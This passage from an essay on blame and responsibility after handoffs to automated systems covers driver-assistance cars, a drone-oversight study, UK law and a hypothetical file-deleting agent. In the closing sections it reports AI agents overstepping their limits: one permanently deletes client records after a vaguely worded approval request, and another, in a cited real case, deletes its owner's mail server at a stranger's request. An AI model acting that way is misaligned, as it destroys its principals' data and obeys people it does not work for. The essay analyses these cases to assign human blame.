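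Ana may also owe the injured person something. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did everything the obligation required. The lorry driver meets both conditions. The child's parents can ask him to explain what happened, and he might only need to say that he did his best, or to apologise. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect them, and they could blame him for that.

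Other philosophers think this asks too much. David Shoemaker, whom Kiener cites, holds that the driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgement of his that he could defend or revise. Even if Kiener is right, his conditions apply equally to Ana and Ben, because they don't depend on how long after the handoff the harm occurred. They can also apply to the engineers who shipped the faulty update.

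The philosopher Susan Wolf similarly thinks it is a virtue to take responsibility for the consequences of what we do, even when we are not to blame for them. She compares it to generosity because both involve giving more than justice requires. Moore objects that if people should blame themselves more when they cause more harm, we have no good reason to deny that they are more blameworthy. That is a fair objection to anyone who wants Ana to blame herself, but it does not apply if we only want her to regret the injury and say so.

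A person can also deserve blame without having anyone to apologise to. If Carla ignored the manufacturer's warning, she was as careless as Ana and Ben were in that version of the story, but her handoff hurt nobody. She may feel only relief when she hears what happened a minute after she left.

If Ana is innocent but visits the injured person and says she is sorry, people could easily take this as an admission of fault. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* argues that we should find ways to respond, without blame, to people who cause harm through no fault of their own. It looks for ideas in tort law and in restorative justice, which brings together those who caused a harm and those who suffered it. Such a meeting could let Ana explain what happened and apologise, and leave the investigators to decide who was at fault.

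## If not closeness, what should responsibility for a handoff rest on?

To decide whether Ana was at fault, investigators need a standard that doesn't depend on how recently she handed over control. There are at least five candidates. A person might be responsible because they could really have changed the outcome, knew of the risk, had knowingly accepted a duty, added to the risk, or benefited from the system. We can test each ground by looking for people who meet it but deserve no blame, and for people who deserve blame without meeting it.

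### Testing the five grounds

The ability to change the outcome is the strongest alternative to closeness, partly because people so often infer one from the other. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running software agents that write code, says this ability requires the authority to halt the action, information about what the system is doing, tools to change it, and time to intervene. The guide concludes that when someone who lacks one of these takes the blame, responsibility has followed "proximity rather than control". Summer Yue had the authority to stop her agent from deleting her email and could see what it was doing, but she lacked the tools to stop it from her phone. The guide suggests moving responsibility to the role that already has the controls. An employer could also give the operator the missing tools or time, but changing the job description alone would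 not give the operator control.

Being able to intervene is not enough for blame, since a front-seat passenger could often grab the wheel but usually has no duty to. A person can also deserve blame without being able to intervene at the moment of the harm, as when a driver is too drunk to brake in time and crashes.

Knowledge of the risk is also not enough by itself. An engineer who reports a fault to a manager and is ignored may know more about the danger than anyone else and deserve the least blame. A company that never tests its product should not escape blame because it knows nothing, and participants in the hacking experiments seem to have agreed. According to *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, they judged the developer about equally whether it had skipped the safety tests or had run them and ignored the results for profit. The two versions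 also differed in what the user asked for, so this is not a clean comparison. The relevant knowledge is what a person knew or would have known if they had taken reasonable care.

A duty counts for more if the person knew what they were accepting. The guide to coding agents describes interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which found gaps between what users expected the car to do and what it did. The users also followed the operating rules inconsistently. Marketing can cause such misunderstandings. From 7 January 2027, British regulations will restrict words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" in advertising to vehicles that the government has listed or authorised as able to drive themselves, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). A company that tells drivers their car drives itself has weak grounds for blaming them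 if they don't watch the road.

Contribution to risk often points away from the nearest person. On the invented figures used earlier, a three-hour journey with the faulty update had a 0.18 per cent chance of ending in a swerve. If 10,000 drivers each made one such journey, we would expect

10,000 × 0.0018 = 18 swerves.

Each driver added a ten-thousandth of that risk, while whoever shipped the update added to the risk of every journey. But careful makers of a popular car also contribute to more crashes than careless makers of a car that hardly anyone buys, so we have to find a fault before we can use the size of the risk to judge how serious it was.

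Benefit is the weakest ground for blame. The patient in a self-driving ambulance benefits from it more than anyone but isn't to blame for a crash, and an engineer who is to blame for skipping a test may gain nothing. Benefit is a better ground for liability, because it is reasonable for a firm that profits from an automated system to pay for the damage the system causes.

A person is to blame only if they had control, acted knowingly or in careless ignorance, and failed to do what they owed to others. These conditions are close to those Porter and colleagues gave. The remaining difficulty is recognising control, because an operator can appear to have it, even to themselves, when they do not.

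### Choices that only look like control

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible people feel when an automated system limits their choices. Their 274 participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone in flight. In each, a sound signalled that the drone was in trouble and that the participant had to deal with it. Ten seconds later, six actions appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or one of the actions.

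In the last video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone". Those with one available action felt significantly less responsible than everyone else and saw less of a causal link between themselves and the crash. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six actions.

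Participants with two or more options felt more responsible for that crash than the others did, although nobody in any group could have prevented it. Their reaction was understandable, because the AI had always left the correct action available in the earlier videos and nobody told them that the last one was different. But an employer could deliberately produce the same feeling by giving an overseer two buttons when neither helps. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and say that oversight based on them is neither effective nor morally responsible.

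The study measured how participants judged themselves in a simulation where nothing was at stake, so we can't infer from it how much outsiders would blame them. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between the groups. According to the abstract, neither did ratings of the AI, but the results section includes a difference between the group with one action and the group with six.

Limiting the choices improved performance only when it left a single action. Participants with two or four actions did no better than those with all six. In this task, at least, the only help that made the drone safer also removed the overseer's choice. An employer that decides the extra safety is worth losing that choice should not keep treating the overseer as the person who decided.

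### Meaningful human control

The most developed attempt to define control without closeness comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Some critics argued that a human operator must decide on each attack at about the time it happens. Others replied that commanders could keep control by planning properly before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, agreed that a person in control need not be near the outcome in space or time, or be its proximate cause. But they did not think good procedures would be enough, and proposed two conditions a system must meet.

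Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza and extended it to decisions that people make through machines. On the original theory, people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a severe phobia fails the first condition, and someone under hypnosis would fail the second.

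Their first condition is tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it, so that its behaviour would have changed accordingly if either had been different. They give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Autopilot's check on drivers had a similar defect, because it tracked hands on the wheel instead of attention.

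The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system should track, and the answer can change whether the system counts as under human control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which applies their account to software agents, points out that a system can track the reasons of people close to it perfectly but fail to track those of people further away. For example, an agent that empties a mailbox exactly as its user wishes may break the employer's rules on keeping records. An agent that obeys whoever spoke to it last is under that person's control only in a weak sense.

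The two conditions are better at showing that control is missing than at dividing blame. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) notes that responsibility for an automated car could be spread over government, regulators, manufacturers and the driver, and that researchers lack methods for directly evaluating whether drivers' interaction with a car supports meaningful human control. A cynical company might try to satisfy the tracing condition by training one operator thoroughly and telling them that they will take the blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would object that tracing is meant to ensure that somebody can prevent the harm, as well as to find somebody to blame afterwards. An operator with a fifth of a second to react can't prevent the harm, however well they understand the danger.

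### Tracing a lapse back to an earlier choice

The tracing condition adapts an older philosophical explanation of why a drunk driver deserves blame. The driver may be unable to brake in time, but they chose to drink knowing that they would drive, and we trace responsibility back to that choice. Tracing can also clear the driver, if someone else secretly drugged their tea.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the idea to a pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system. Before flying, the pilot should check whether the system will allow them to do their duty in an emergency. A pilot who skips the check, and later finds that they are "locked in" to a system that prevents them from avoiding a collision, may be responsible because of the earlier omission. But no pilot can inspect everything, so pilots rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of those people failed in their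 duty, responsibility may trace back to that person. Designers also owe it to pilots to make the check reasonably easy.

The main objection is that people often make the earlier choice without foreseeing where it will lead. The philosopher Manuel Vargas argues that this is a problem in many cases where philosophers rely on tracing. Drunk driving is an unusually easy case, since everyone knows what alcohol does to drivers. Someone who accepts a job watching an automated system may have no idea that attention fails after about half an hour. A driver who lets a car do most of the driving for five years doesn't choose on any particular day to lose the skill.

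We should trace responsibility only as far back as a choice at which the person could have foreseen harm of roughly this kind. We should not pretend that these people foresaw more than they did to make tracing work. If a person made no such choice, responsibility may still trace to somebody else, such as an employer who knew the research on attention and set eight-hour shifts anyway. In Tempe, Vasquez could have seen the danger of starting a television show before a drive without knowing any research.

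### If we excuse the nearest person, is anyone left to blame?

We hold the operator of an ordinary machine responsible for what it does as long as it works as the manual describes, but not if the brakes fail without warning. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this rule fails for machines that learn. He thought that neither their makers nor their operators could be morally responsible or liable, because they cannot predict, even in principle, what the machines will do. Society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which no one seems to meet the conditions for blame.

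The argument sets too high a standard of foresight for responsibility. A dog's owner can foresee that it may bite someone without knowing whom. Similarly, a developer can foresee that an agent with permission to delete files may delete the wrong one, even without knowing which. So designers and deployers can still be responsible, because they decide how much to test a system and how much access to give it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* likewise argues that using autonomous systems does not necessarily leave a gap in responsibility.

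Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a more believable way for a gap to arise. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they were poorly trained. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so nobody meets the tracing condition. Even here, calling this a gap may excuse people who were at fault. If the programmers had reason to suspect that commanders misunderstood the weapon, they were at fault for keeping quiet, and whoever decided how much training to provide may also be to blame.

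Sometimes everyone has taken reasonable care. If the best available tests could not have found the fault in Ana's car, nobody deserves blame for the injury, and blaming Ana would be unjust. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* suggests that the more useful task is to close a "control-gap" by building systems with a morally acceptable level of risk. That is sensible advice before an accident, but it doesn't compensate someone who has already been injured.

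Victims can be compensated before anyone settles who was at fault. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* describes a British law of 2018 that works this way for insured automated vehicles. If a vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victims, who may include the person in the driving seat. The insurer can then try to recover the money from anyone who was legally responsible, such as a negligent driver or the vehicle's producer.

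When a jury has to divide fault, someone must also decide who takes any share that seems to belong to the machine. Nguyen and colleagues use, as one possible reference point, the view that the company that deployed the AI should take all of it. A juror who first gave the company 40 per cent and the AI 15 would then give the company 55 per cent and leave the user's share unchanged. If the company chose the system and controlled its access, this is easier to defend than increasing everyone's share in proportion, because removing the AI from the calculation doesn't mean the user had any more control.

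### A British rule that starts the clock at the warning

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* replaces closeness with a rule about who had the job of driving. While an authorised vehicle drives itself, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from how it drives. A company or individual, the "authorised self-driving entity", is generally responsible for ensuring that the vehicle can still drive safely and legally. The user-in-charge must still be awake, sober, licensed and in the driving seat, because the immunity does not cover the driver's own condition. If Ana's and Ben's cars were authorised under the Act, both drivers would be immune from prosecution for the swerve, whether it came 8 seconds or 3 hours after the handoff.

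The immunity can end after a transition demand. The user remains protected during the transition period, and the car must keep driving safely and legally, so far as regulators can reasonably secure this. When the period ends, the car gives another signal and the user becomes responsible, even if they have not taken the wheel. However, the user is not responsible for an offence that happens because the car then fails to deal safely with their lack of response.

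Drivers who have taken back control also have some protection if an offence results from something the car did earlier. They are guilty only if their own driving since taking over also contributed and fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". Someone who gets control back one second before a crash is therefore not guilty just because they were holding the wheel.

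This rule also uses a clock, but the clock starts at a warning instead of counting back from the harm. With a ten-second transition period, a user might be immune for an offence after nine seconds but not after eleven. That is a sharp line between two similar people, but they can tell from the signals which side they are on. Ana had no way of knowing that anything would happen after 8 seconds. The Act does not set the length of the period. The department describes the ten seconds in the United Nations rules as a de facto benchmark, while a draft UN regulation would leave manufacturers to justify the length they choose.

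Under the Act, a user also loses the immunity if they deliberately tamper with the car so that it drives itself somewhere it is not authorised to. They lose it for what the car does there, even if the tampering happened weeks before. The early act counts against them because it was deliberate.

The rule still puts a burden on the nearest person. Anyone who claims the immunity in a criminal court must generally prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the immunity had not ended. Courts will probably decide many of these cases from the car's records. The department expects those records to show when the car starts and stops driving itself and when a human steers or brakes.

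Nobody can rely on any of this yet, because a user-in-charge needs an authorised vehicle, and the power to authorise vehicles under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* was still listed as not in force in June 2026. The part on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, but Simmons & Simmons reported in July that much of the rest still depended on secondary legislation. The Department for Transport expects the full Act to take effect from the second half of 2027.

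### The click at 11.40

Software agents have no equivalent of the user-in-charge, so we have to apply the grounds ourselves. Suppose Dora, who works for a small accountancy firm, asks an agent at nine one morning to remove duplicate files from the firm's shared drive. By 11.40 she has received 60 approval requests. The last one reads "Tidy client folders?", and she approves it. The agent then runs on its own until four in the afternoon, when it permanently deletes three years of client records because it wrongly treated files with the same name as copies.

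The firm deployed the agent with permission to delete anything on the drive, and kept no backup. The developer had seen the same mistake in its tests but released the agent without a warning.

| Ground | Dora, the user | The firm, the deployer | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to change the outcome | Could refuse, but could not see what she was refusing | Could restrict access and keep backups | Could correct the fault or the wording of the request |
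| Knowledge of the risk | Did not know of the fault | Should have known that agents can delete the wrong files | Knew from its tests |
| Duty | To read requests with reasonable care | To protect its clients' records | To test the agent and warn customers |
| Contribution to risk | One job | Every job on the drive | Every customer's jobs |
| Benefit | Saved some dull work | Saved staff time | Earned a fee |

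Dora's click was the last human act before the loss, so under a rule of closeness she would be the first person to blame. On the other grounds, she deserves very little blame. She could have refused the request, but the wording gave her no reason to. If checking each request properly meant spending four minutes looking in the folders, 60 requests would have taken four hours, perhaps longer than removing the duplicates herself. Her approval was close to what Faas and colleagues call a pseudo-choice.

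She would deserve much more blame if the request had read "Permanently delete 4,000 client records?" and she had approved it without looking. The click would have come at the same time and had the same effect, but she would have had the information she needed to prevent the loss.

The firm had the most control, because a backup would have made the deletion harmless whatever Dora and the developer did. The developer knew the most. It is hard to say whether the firm or the developer deserves more blame, and we can't use these grounds to assign exact shares. The firm may owe its clients compensation even if it deserves no blame.

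*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a real case that raises similar questions. An agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge or consent. The paper discusses who was at fault and notes that people often treat the owner as responsible, although agents do not reliably behave as if they answer to the owner. On the grounds set out here, the owner's blame would depend on whether they had been careless in giving the agent so much power, while the other person's would depend on what they knew the request would do.

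In another version of Dora's story, she grows tired of the requests three weeks before the loss. She reads a warning that the agent may delete live records and that the drive has no backup, but turns off approval for deletions anyway. She instructs the agent to remove anything it classifies as no longer needed by the firm, then goes on leave. Her colleague Emil knows none of this. After a routine restart, the agent displays the prompt "Resume scheduled tasks?" and he approves. A minute later, the records are gone.

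Dora knew the danger, could have avoided it and owed the clients more care, while Emil had no reason to refuse. Yet a rule of closeness would now blame Emil and excuse Dora, because she had not touched the agent for weeks. Tracing leads back to her instruction, and the objection about foresight does not help her, because she had read the warning. The developer has a better defence than before, since it gave that warning. The firm still has to explain why one employee could turn off approval for deletions on a drive with no backup.
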